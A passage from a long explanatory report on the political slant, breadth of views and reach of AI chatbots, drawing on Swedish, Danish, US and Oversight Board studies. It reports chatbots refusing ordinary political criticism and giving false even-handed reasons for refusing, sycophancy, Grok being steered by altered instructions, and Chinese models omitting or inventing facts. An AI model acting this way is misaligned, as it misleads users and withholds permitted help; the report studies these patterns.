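The researchers then compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. On average, all six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, with Grok practically tied between them and the conservative Moderates. The differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Being closest to a party is also weak evidence of sharing its views, because the quizzes gave parties no neutral option, so each party's position on an issue is −2, −1, +1 or +2. An assistant that wrote only balanced text would score 0 on every issue, one point away from a party's mild answers and two from its strong ones.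 It would therefore come out closest to the party with the fewest strong answers, whatever that party stood for.

The title of Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) is a fair summary of the result, as long as the middle means that no party benefits overall. A model can meet that definition by writing balanced text, by writing one-sided texts that cancel out, or by agreeing with left-wing and right-wing proposals alike, and a user would have a different experience in each case. The ratings still need checking, because two human coders had not finished reviewing a sample of 540 texts.

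### Advice on whom to vote for

Asking an AI model for a voting recommendation can bring out preferences that asking for an essay about the euro does not. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues tested models in Denmark using both questionnaires and requests for recommendations. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, a press summary of the work, the models' answers to a Danish election quiz placed them at or to the left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

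The researchers then created fictional voters from real candidates' quiz answers and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance, a free-market party on the right. Some models never put the Conservatives, the centre-right party Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

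A model's own quiz answers were a poor guide to its advice. Models whose answers were close to the Social Democrats recommended a party on the free-market right unusually often, while neglecting other parties on the right. Brandl notes that nobody can see why a chatbot recommends a particular party. Models trained mainly on English text may have learned more about some Danish parties than others. In that case the pattern would reflect missing information more than ideology, though the neglected parties would still be at a disadvantage.

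### What an average can hide

Two assistants can both have an average slant of zero and still give different answers. In the town with the disputed high street, one might give balanced answers about everything. The other might argue strongly for closing the street to cars, which is the left's position in this town, and just as strongly for cutting the council tax, which is the right's. A resident who asks the second assistant about the high street gets a one-sided answer, and the assistant's opposite slant on council tax doesn't make that answer more balanced.

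Aldahoul and colleagues found this pattern when they had 31 models vote on 495 bills from the US Congress, rule on 59 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. Politicians, judges and voters had faced the same choices, so the researchers could place them and the models on common scales.

Researchers found that a small overall lean was often the sum of strong leans in opposite directions. The same model might be to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Political scientists have long known that many voters who look moderate also have strong opinions that don't line up with either party, while some have mild opinions and some have none.

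Placement also depended heavily on the comparison group. Compared with members of Congress, the models fell between the two parties on ordinary partisan questions, but on a second scale, which mostly reflects civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of congressional Democrats. Compared with voters, the models looked clearly Democratic, and even the most conservative of them were only slightly to the right of people who call themselves weak Democrats. These placements are out of date because the models were from 2025 or earlier, but it is still true that an average can hide large differences on individual issues. In Sweden, for example, Grok was as close to the Social Democrats as to the Moderates on the overall measure, although it was far more conservative than the other models on several of the most heated issues.

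Any influence would also work issue by issue. In an experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues found that people who discussed a political issue with a chatbot became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's position on it. If AI answers affect what people consider reasonable, the acceptable range might move left on one subject and right on another, with no change in the average across issues.

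### Pulling people away from the extremes

John Burn-Murdoch used the third method in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a *Financial Times* column of 28 March 2026. He had language models play users with opinions on 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study and discuss them with well-known chatbots. Every chatbot drew the simulated users away from the extremes. Grok drew them towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew them towards the centre-left.

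The calculation behind this matters for what the test can prove. According to James Rosen-Birch's critique in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch took the user's first opinion and the chatbot's response and averaged them, with a weight of 80% on the user and 20% on the chatbot:

new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × position of the answer

In the town, positions run from 1, a ban on cars in the whole centre, to 5, more parking. If an assistant always answers at 3, a resident at 1 moves to 1.4 and a resident at 5 moves to 4.6. The average stays at 3, but the spread of opinion shrinks by a fifth. If the assistant always answers at 2, the spread shrinks by the same fifth and the average falls to 2.8. Convergence and slant can therefore happen together when the assistant favours an off-centre position.

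With this formula, anyone at the end of the scale must move inwards unless the chatbot takes the same extreme position. The test therefore measured where the answers fell on the scale but assumed how far they would move people. Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% came from a study in which researchers had told models to persuade, and that most conversations are not like that. He also objects to using one language model to play a person talking to another model, since models tend to be agreeable.

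His other objection concerns sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The formula gives no movement if the assistant's answer always matches the user's opinion, and half the pull if the answer moves halfway toward that opinion. Burn-Murdoch's result suggests that the chatbots did not fully echo his simulated users, but it does not cover real people with months of conversation history. The Swedish study has the same gap. Bastiaan Bruinsma told Chalmers University of Technology that regular use brings in the user's history, and that the team wants to study this next.

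Only the finding about which way the answers lean withstands the criticism, and it partly agrees with the Swedish finding. In both, Grok is to the right of the other assistants, and most answers are well short of the extremes.

### Where slant comes from

AI assistants from rival companies mostly take similar positions, unlike rival newspapers, partly because they learned from much the same writing. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* notes that the largest sources in data used to train two well-known models included Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and a publisher of scientific journals, and that newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share of the training text than of the internet. Professional writers and volunteer encyclopaedia editors are not a representative sample of the public.

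According to the magazine The Argument, companies then train their models further, coaching them towards mainstream expert opinion and away from fringe positions. The researchers who do this come from a small pool and move between the same few companies. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the magazine, put 15 questions to three chatbots, one of them Chinese, and found that they expressed liberal and secular values even in languages whose typical speakers do not hold those values.

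The quickest way to change an assistant's slant is to change the standing instructions its owner gives it, and the clearest examples involve Grok. In May 2025 its account on X, the social network that Musk also owns, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about an organised campaign to kill the country's white population. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that told it to give a particular response on a political topic, and promised to publish the instructions from then on.

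Later that year xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to assume that the media were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company had to withdraw many of the changes. The Argument takes this as a sign of how hard it is to steer a model away from the text it was trained on, and mentions two analyses from around that time in which Grok still leaned left overall or on social questions. But Bruinsma and colleagues tested a later version in August 2026 and found it more conservative than the other models on social questions. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links this to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

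Tsirtsis and colleagues looked for something subtler than those two incidents in "Explain this post", a button on X that has Grok give background on another person's post. The instructions behind the button are public, so the researchers could reproduce it. They ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok returns three short claims each time, which made 1,170 claims in total. Another model then sorted the claims into pro-choice, neutral and pro-life.

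When a post was pro-choice, 35% of the claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers call the difference between the two rates of support the support bias. After adjusting for repeated runs, they estimated that a pro-life post was about 24 percentage points more likely than a pro-choice one to get a claim that supported it. The uncertainty is wide, from 9 to 38 points, because there were only 78 posts.

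The instructions contain four guidelines for a good response, so the researchers removed them one at a time. Most of the bias came from the guideline to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", where "based" is internet slang for being unafraid of disapproval. Without it, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion or favour a party. Its effect may have depended on which views the model treated as mainstream, which it would have learned from its training. If the training text made pro-choice views look like the establishment position, then challenging the establishment meant favouring pro-life views. The same instruction might push answers the opposite way on a subject where the training text made conservative views look mainstream. The audit covered only abortion, so this remains a guess, but it is a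 reason to judge instructions by the answers they produce and not by how neutral they sound.

### Convergence and the return of the experts

Some writers think that the similarity between assistants would benefit public debate. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Matthews distinguishes communication technologies that make people's views of reality diverge from those that make them converge. The printing press made them diverge, because readers could compare contradictory texts and print new ones. Social media did the same by showing each user a different feed. American network television made them converge. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three similar newscasts.

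Matthews groups language models with television because they learn from similar text and, until a user gives them context, behave in much the same way for everyone. His main example is the killing of Renee Good, whom an immigration officer shot in her car in Minneapolis. People on X who hoped to justify the shooting asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run the officer over, and Grok answered that she had not. Other companies' models gave similar answers. People who wanted to believe different things therefore got the same account, even from a chatbot whose owner many of them admired.

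The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (3 March 2026) that social media moved power from experts and editors to ordinary people, along with their biases, and that language models move it back. Williams calls this "technocratising", in a passage quoted at length in Roper (2026), *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*. He also argues from commercial incentives. Social media companies earn money from attention, which rewards outrage, while AI companies hope to earn it by selling something like expert help to everybody. Partisan or false answers make that help less useful and bring legal trouble. The news site Hvylya reports that Williams compares the result to the "intelligence bureaus" that Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to gather facts scientifically and explain them to a public too busy to gather its own.

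The evidence partly supports both Williams and Matthews. Most of the models in the Swedish study had similar profiles, and the chatbots in Burn-Murdoch's analysis pulled towards the centre. But the argument is strongest for questions that can be checked against video, like the one about Renee Good. Most political disputes mix such questions with others that no video could answer.

In the high street example, a traffic engineer can estimate how much cleaner the air would be without cars, and an economist can estimate what the shops would lose, but neither has special authority on how much trade a town should give up for cleaner air. The same is true of most of the Swedish proposals, such as banning burqas or lowering the age of criminal responsibility. If an assistant presents the usual view among educated professionals as the expert view, it presents their values as knowledge. People who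 disagree may then conclude that their opinion is ignorant, when it is only less common among those who write the training text. This would matter a great deal for the range of acceptable opinions, because a view is harder to voice when people think it is mistaken than when they think it is unpopular.

Convergence can also shut out people who are right, as Matthews acknowledges. In 1961 the head of CBS dismissed the reporter Howard K. Smith for editorialising in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. A few years later Smith could have said the same things without trouble. Network news gave Americans a shared reality, but for a time it was one in which open support for civil rights protesters counted as bias. According to The Argument, when chatbots are wrong, they tend to err towards the mainstream. This is good most of the time, but when the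 mainstream is wrong, millions of people get the same error and few come across the correction.

Experts might not gain at all. In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) expects AI to weaken their authority. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and resented laypeople who questioned him. A patient with an AI assistant no longer has to take such an expert's word. Page's argument can be reconciled with Williams's, because an assistant that reflects what most researchers think would strengthen the profession's shared view while making it harder for any single member, such as Raoult, to rely on a title.

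The most serious objection concerns ownership. Roper, a South African columnist, replies to Williams that society would be exchanging one set of media owners for another that is less interested in holding power to account than the average newspaper. Matthews found it reassuring that Grok's answers did not reflect Musk's politics, even though his company trained it. By August 2026, that was no longer so clear for answers on migration and gender in Sweden. Governments could shape AI answers to fit their politics more thoroughly. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful scenario, in which citizens use AI to check what politicians tell them, and another that resembles Orwell's *1984*.

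Owners have a commercial reason for restraint, as Williams argues. A chatbot that praises Hitler embarrasses the company and drives customers away, which is roughly what happened in 2025. But commercial pressure protects users only from changes they can notice. The guideline behind the abortion results was a single line in a published document, and researchers needed more than a thousand claims to find out what it did.

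## How many views AI answers include, and what they refuse to write

An answer can favour neither side of an argument and still leave out much of what people think about it. Suppose a developer wants to build flats on the old football ground in the town with the disputed high street. The 100 residents hold five different views on the plan.

| View | Residents who hold it |
|---|---|
| Build, because the town needs homes | 35 |
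| Don't build, because the town has too little green space | 30 |
| Build only if the council owns the flats and keeps rents low | 15 |
| Don't build until the doctors' surgery and the sewers can cope | 12 |
| Let residents decide in a referendum | 8 |

Someone asks an AI assistant about the plan and gets one paragraph on the housing shortage and an equally long one on green space. A researcher looking for slant would find none, but the answer leaves out the view of 35 residents. A newcomer who read it would think the dispute was only about housing and green space, and might find it odd when a neighbour brought up the sewers.

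### How to score an answer's breadth

Researchers call an answer "Overton pluralistic" if it includes every reasonable view on a question. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, who described the idea in 2024, distinguished it from two other ways a model can reflect a divided public. A steerable model argues for whichever view the user requests. A distributional model varies its answers in proportion to public opinion, so if 35% of people wanted more homes built, about 35 in every 100 answers would argue for building them. Of the three, only the Overton pluralistic approach shows every reasonable view to someone who asks just once.

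Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score. They recruited 1,208 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions. Fifteen were political, on subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty. The other 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each person took three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For every question, they:

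1. wrote down their own view in a few sentences;
2. rated answers from eight models, from 1 to 5, for how well each represented their perspective;
3. voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

An algorithm grouped people who had voted the same way on the statements, and each group counted as one view. The algorithm had no preset number of views to find. Among the political questions, it found three views on trans rights and 19 on firing government workers. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups' opinions partly overlapped.

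An answer covers a view if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The score for one question is then

coverage = number of views covered ÷ number of views found

and a model's overall score is its average across all the questions. A weighted version counts each view by the share of people who hold it.

In the football ground example, suppose the residents who want homes rate the answer 4.3 on average and those who want green space rate it 4.1. The other three groups rate it 3.2, 2.6 and 1.8. The answer covers two of the five views, so its coverage is 0.40, and its weighted coverage is 0.65 because 65 residents hold those two views. Now suppose the assistant adds a paragraph about council-owned flats. The residents who want those flats raise their average rating to 4.2, but those who want homes feel less well represented by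 the longer answer and lower theirs to 3.9. Coverage is still 0.40 and weighted coverage falls to 0.45, although the answer includes one more view.

### What the models scored

The eight models covered 39% of views on average, from 35% for Google's Gemma 3 to 42% for DeepSeek V3. The average weighted score was 0.48. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 narrowly beat that. The models scored lower on political questions, with unweighted scores between 0.22 and 0.36. On the death penalty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of nine views, and only 3% of participants held those two, so larger groups can feel left out as well as small minorities.

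The gun control results suggest that the measure is strict. Participants held six views, and seven of the eight models covered none of them. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two, which about 66% of participants held. The other seven models probably presented the case for stricter laws alongside the case against, so supporters of stricter laws felt only partly represented. A low score doesn't prove that a view is missing. A reader could still learn from such an answer that reasonable people hold the view, which is what matters most for the range of opinions the public considers acceptable.

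Poole-Dayan and colleagues also pooled the eight models, counting a view as covered if any one of them covered it. Coverage rose to 69%, so a person who consults several assistants will find more views than someone who consults one. But if each model had missed views independently, pooled coverage would have been about 98% (1 − 0.61⁸), so the models must often have missed the same views. Noelle-Neumann's condition that sources agree with one another seems to hold for what assistants leave out as well as for what they favour.

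Seven of these models had also been in an earlier study of how slanted people found their answers. The models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer views, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, this could easily be due to chance, but it is plausible that vague, centrist answers seem neutral because they offend nobody, even though they represent few people's views.

The eight models all date from 2025 or earlier. For three newer ones, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how people would rate the answers to the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all eleven, so newer models did not reliably cover a broader range of views. The predictions ranked models in nearly the same order as human ratings did, but overrated Claude by about 0.10.

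Researchers had reported that the training that makes models agreeable and polished also makes their answers less varied. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that much of the lost variety was irrelevant or unhelpful text, and that trained models combine into one longer answer what an untrained model would spread over several. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which compares models' answers with the claims people make in real online discussions, has a more worrying finding. Models covered fewer of those claims when given the user's beliefs. Participants in Poole-Dayan's study rated answers to questions asked without that information, so regular users, whose assistants may have information about their politics, could be getting narrower answers than the scores suggest.

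### What a model will write if someone asks

A model may leave a view out of its usual answer and still argue for it on request. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) measured both the positions models take by default and the range they will argue for when asked. They used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on two scales from −10 to +10, one from the economic left to the right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. To find each model's default position, they had 27 models write a short essay on each statement, and another model rated how far each essay agreed with it. Then they had the models write the essays again in eight extreme roles, such as a left-wing authoritarian. Plotted on the two scales, the positions in those essays mark out an area that the researchers call the model's Overton window. This window shows only what a model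 will write, not what the public finds acceptable.

| Model | Default, economic | Default, social | Share of the map inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | −0.4 | −3.2 | 56.8% |
| Llama 4 | −6.4 | −4.7 | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.4 | +1.2 | 1.3% |

DeepSeek-R1's default position is close to the centre, and it hardly moved from there whatever role it was given. GPT-5 mini's default is well to the left, but it will write essays from positions across most of the political map. Measuring only slant would make DeepSeek-R1 look like the best model in this table, without showing how narrow its range is. Most of the 27 models did not reach the authoritarian extremes or the corner that combines free markets with social liberalism.

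A small window could mean that a model refuses, or that it plays a role badly. The second explanation is more likely for the oldest models, and windows grew as companies released new versions, with Meta's going from 1.7% for Llama 2 to 50.6% for Llama 4. In the Swedish study, the 2026 models argued for or against almost any proposal when the request named a side. So for ordinary domestic policy, what models include by default matters more than what they refuse to write, because a resident who has never heard the argument about the sewers won't think to ask for it.

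### Training a model to cover more views

Companies could try to train models to include more views by default. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, tried this with four small models. During training, a model writes several answers to the same question, each with a list of perspectives. A program compares each list with a set of reference views and matches each perspective to at most one of them. An answer can earn up to 1.5 points for covering the reference views, 0.3 for perspectives that differ from one another and 0.2 for correct formatting. The training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring ones.

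Without the points for distinct perspectives, the model's answers kept getting longer, because padding was an easy way to match more of the list. But when those points carried as much weight as coverage, coverage fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five reference views. Coverage is scored from 0 to 100, based on how strongly another model judged that an answer expressed the reference views.

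On the same scale, Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 27.3 when explicitly asked for many perspectives. After training, it averaged 47.2 without being asked for them, while the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked. Training also raised Qwen's score from 0.34 to 0.43 on a version of Poole-Dayan's benchmark that uses a model as judge, but there it had no advantage over GPT-5.4, which scored 0.44.

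The main weakness is the list of reference views. A language model wrote the original list and people reviewed it, so the training rewards a model for reproducing the range of views another model generated. If the list for the football ground left out the sewers, the training would not reward a model for mentioning them. Lists that start from what people write, as in Poole-Dayan's study, would be slower to collect but safer.

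### Refusing to criticise

Coverage scores don't distinguish a refusal from an answer that overlooks a view. Users, however, usually can't tell when an answer is incomplete, whereas a refusal is obvious and may lead them to conclude that their request was improper.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examines refusals in detail. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts. Its study included ten models, one of them Meta's, but Meta had no role in the research. The study covered ten places. Five actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, the Board chose four targets: a high office, a named leader, an institution and the government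 as a whole.

In March 2026 the researchers sent each model seven requests about every target, five times each, and collected 13,524 responses. Two requests were for criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three were for yes-or-no opinions on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest and whether the user should support the target. The last two were for a justification of violence and a limerick about it.

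On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, but the rates differed greatly between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
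| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The reasons models gave for refusing were often false. Claude refused four out of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, and in one refusal it said it applied the same rule to any political figure, "regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would think the policy was even-handed.

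The models don't seem to have been protecting governments they favored. They refused 41% of requests for opinions in both groups of places. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The model's reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those answers against protesting. Advising against protest because of the risk is sensible for someone in Riyadh, but the requests came from an Australian internet address. The Oversight Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate about events in China or Saudi Arabia, which Australian law allows.

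Nobody outside the companies can say what causes the pattern. Laws cannot fully explain it, because Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate even though people there can criticise their leaders freely. The models may have learned to treat Taiwan itself as a delicate subject. The study also bypassed the apps most people use, where a company's instructions might increase or reduce refusals. All the requests were in English.

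### Omissions and inventions in Chinese models

The Chinese government restricts what companies' AI models may generate. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering such services to the public. In a peer-reviewed study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, mostly in 100 separate conversations each.

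When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model refused more than 3%. Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Some errors were omissions, such as an answer about internet censorship that described the government's management of the internet as lawful but never mentioned the system that blocks foreign websites. Others were inventions, such as an answer that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

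Censorship of Chinese text might have kept models from learning about these subjects, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between Chinese and American models. If it did, switching to English should have removed most of the gap, but the language made much less difference than whether the model was Chinese or American. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive political questions, which counts against a general lack of ability. The one Chinese model that predated the rules refused least, but it came from a university project, so the rules may not be the reason. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the censorship.

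A government can also influence models built in other countries. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and links this to state control of the media. Such an answer is harder to notice than a refusal because the user gets a fluent reply and has nothing to compare it with.

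### Views that are rare, false or illegal

Even a company that wanted its AI's answers to include every reasonable view would have to decide which views are reasonable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use a definition from Sorensen, under which an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

With 60 participants per question, the measured coverage of a view that 3% of people hold depends on about two participants' ratings. The unweighted score gives that view the same weight as the majority's, while the weighted score gives it almost none. On gay conversion therapy, three of the models covered only two of 13 views, but 82% of participants held those two. Including the other eleven would make an answer far longer to represent the remaining 18%. Whether an answer includes a rare view should depend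 more on the evidence for it than on how many people hold it. If three residents say that the football ground floods, and flood maps support them, an answer should mention the flooding even if nobody else in town has thought of it.

A false claim that 30% of people believe is a harder case, because it meets the definition through popularity alone. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided most such cases by choosing questions about values, but ordinary conversations mix values with factual claims. Suppose 30 residents oppose the flats because they believe the soil is toxic, and repeated tests have found nothing. The assistant can accurately report that many residents believe this and that the tests contradict them, but those residents might well say that the answer doesn't represent them. A company that trained its model to raise ratings of how well people feel represented would be rewarding it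 for softening the correction.

The third case is a view that many people may hold but that one country forbids them to voice, such as criticism of the Thai king. Nobody knows how common that view is in Thailand, because people have good reason not to tell a pollster. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer criticising the king and cited the Thai law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. Social media companies have sometimes dealt with such laws by blocking a post only in the country concerned. AI companies could do the same and, as the Oversight Board recommends, tell the user which country's restriction applies. A user in Thailand would still not get the flyer, but would know that the refusal was due to a law rather than a judgement about the opinion.

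The usual objection to broad answers is that listing a fringe view makes it look respectable. The Sky News interviews with far-right activists made their views seem more common than they were, and a list in an AI answer might do the same for a fringe view, particularly if every view gets a bullet point of equal length.

Leaving the view out also has drawbacks. Its supporters may conclude that they are alone, and everyone else loses the chance to hear what is wrong with it. An assistant could include the view more safely by giving the case against it, as a critical interviewer would, and by stating how many people hold it. If an answer about the football ground includes the fact that 8 in 100 residents want a referendum, readers are less likely to assume that all five views have equal support.

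## Who asks AI about politics, and whether they get the same answer

An AI answer that leaves the sewers out of the football ground dispute gives one newcomer a partial picture. Such answers can change what the whole town considers reasonable only if many residents get similar ones, and probably only if residents also assume their neighbours have seen them. Villagers in Oaxaca could assume this about the loudspeaker broadcast but not about the CD.

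Newspapers and broadcasters meet both conditions, because everyone who buys the local paper gets the same front page and knows that other readers do too. A chat with an assistant is usually private, and users can't see what answers their neighbours got. Some AI answers are more public, such as Grok's replies to questions under posts on X, which everyone reading the thread can see.

### How many people ask

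About half of American adults now use chatbots, mostly for things other than politics. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), put the share at 49% in February 2026. It found that 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information and 13% used them to get news. More adults used ChatGPT (44%) than Gemini (24%) or Grok (8%). About nine in ten chatbot users therefore use ChatGPT at least some of the time, so any slant or omission in its answers could reach most of them.

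Estimates of how many people ask AI about elections range from 8% to 40%. The low figure comes from another Pew survey, Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). The high one comes from a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, two American non-profits. Researchers at Princeton University cite both figures in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) and attribute the gap to how pollsters ask. Pew counted adults who said in October that they were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections. The Princeton researchers describe the 40% as people who have used AI for election-related information, which could include reading a search summary or asking a single question months earlier.

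Two other polls help show how much the wording matters: AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), which surveyed 1,036 adults in the summer, and Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 in April.

| What people reported | Share of US adults | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Going to a chatbot first to check news about the midterms | 4% | AP-NORC |
| Using a chatbot for information about the 2026 elections | 8% | Van Green |
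| Getting information about the government from a chatbot every day | 11% | AP-NORC |
| Getting it from a chatbot at least once a week | 22% | AP-NORC |
| Having used AI for election-related information | 40% | National Conference on Citizenship and Carter Center |
| Ever using a chatbot to inform themselves about politics | about 44% | Verasight |

The share of people counted as users depends on the cut-off, even when the question stays the same. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 2% of adults often got news from chatbots, 7% sometimes did and 16% rarely did, so the share could accurately be reported as 9% or 25%. The lower figures are a better guide to regular exposure, because the 40% includes people who asked a single question as well as people who ask every day.

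Most of the 8% of U.S. adults who used AI chatbots for election information wanted facts. According to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of them looked up candidates' positions and 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere. Fewer of them (40%, or about 3% of all U.S. adults) wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

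The people who ask are also younger than the electorate. CaucusAI (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, polled 1,892 registered voters in May and found that 15% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The share was 21% among those under 35 and 8% among those over 65. If chatbots affect which opinions seem reasonable, young people's views of what is reasonable might change first, and for a while the generations might disagree about which opinions are acceptable. Undecided voters in the poll were less likely than committed ones to expect to use a chatbot.

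These findings may not hold for long. CaucusAI points out that the share of American voters who looked for political information online rose from 4% in 1996 to 29% in 2004.

### AI answers at the top of a search

Many more people see AI answers without asking for them, because search engines now put an AI-written summary above the list of results. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes, up from 65% in 2025. In Pew's February survey, 60% said they read them.

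Some of those searches are political. In CaucusAI's poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google to learn about candidates, though it is unclear how many political searches produce an AI summary. Surveys may miss much of this exposure. The newsletter Anchor Change argues that people who read an AI summary will "just think they Googled something", and 10% of Pew's respondents weren't sure whether they had ever read one.

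A weak influence on many people can matter more than a strong influence on a few. Suppose that in a town of 100, 8 residents discuss closing the high street with a chatbot and 60 read a search summary about it. If the chatbot lowers each user's estimate of local support for the closure by 10 points, the town's average estimate falls by 0.8 points. If the summary lowers each reader's estimate by only 2 points, the average falls by 1.2. These effect sizes are invented, and in a real town far fewer than 60 in 100 people would search for the high street, but a study of chatbots alone could miss most of any change.

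Search summaries may also be closer to a broadcast, because people know that their neighbours use Google and can easily imagine that they saw the same paragraph. The usage figures measure how many people read the summaries, but not whether they imagine this.

In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. The figures come from its survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. The institute then ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four topics (immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines). Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell by almost exactly the same amount with both tools, even when the researchers instructed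 the chatbots to be more persuasive. The trials therefore showed little sign that people who get one fluent answer end up less well informed than people who get a page of links, which is a common worry.

The results of those trials are encouraging for people's factual beliefs. But a person can learn true things about immigration and still come away with a narrower idea of which policies reasonable people defend, and a test of factual beliefs would not detect that.

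In October 2026, 15% of American chatbot users were asking about the elections, less than half the British share two years earlier. Americans may take less interest in midterms than Britons do in a general election, and the British wording, "information relevant to your vote", may cover more than the American "information about the elections". The wording seems different enough that comparing the two countries means little.

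### What ChatGPT's memory changes

An assistant's wide reach would matter less if every user got a different answer, and assistants increasingly adapt to the person using them. ChatGPT's memory, for example, draws on earlier conversations, including details the user never asked it to keep. Most audits of political answers don't measure this because researchers send their questions straight to the model, without using a real person's account.

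The Princeton researchers tested ChatGPT through people's own accounts. In the last four days before the November 2026 midterms, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first described their politics in a survey that the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent ChatGPT questions about the candidates, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote, asking each one twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated every answer on a scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The models were not told which answers had used memory.

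The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT gives a slightly different answer each time. The researchers measured the gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without it, then subtracted the gap between two answers without memory. Memory added 0.12 SD to the gap, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, it moved answers 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. The SD here measures the spread of slant among answers, so the result doesn't mean that anyone's opinion changed.

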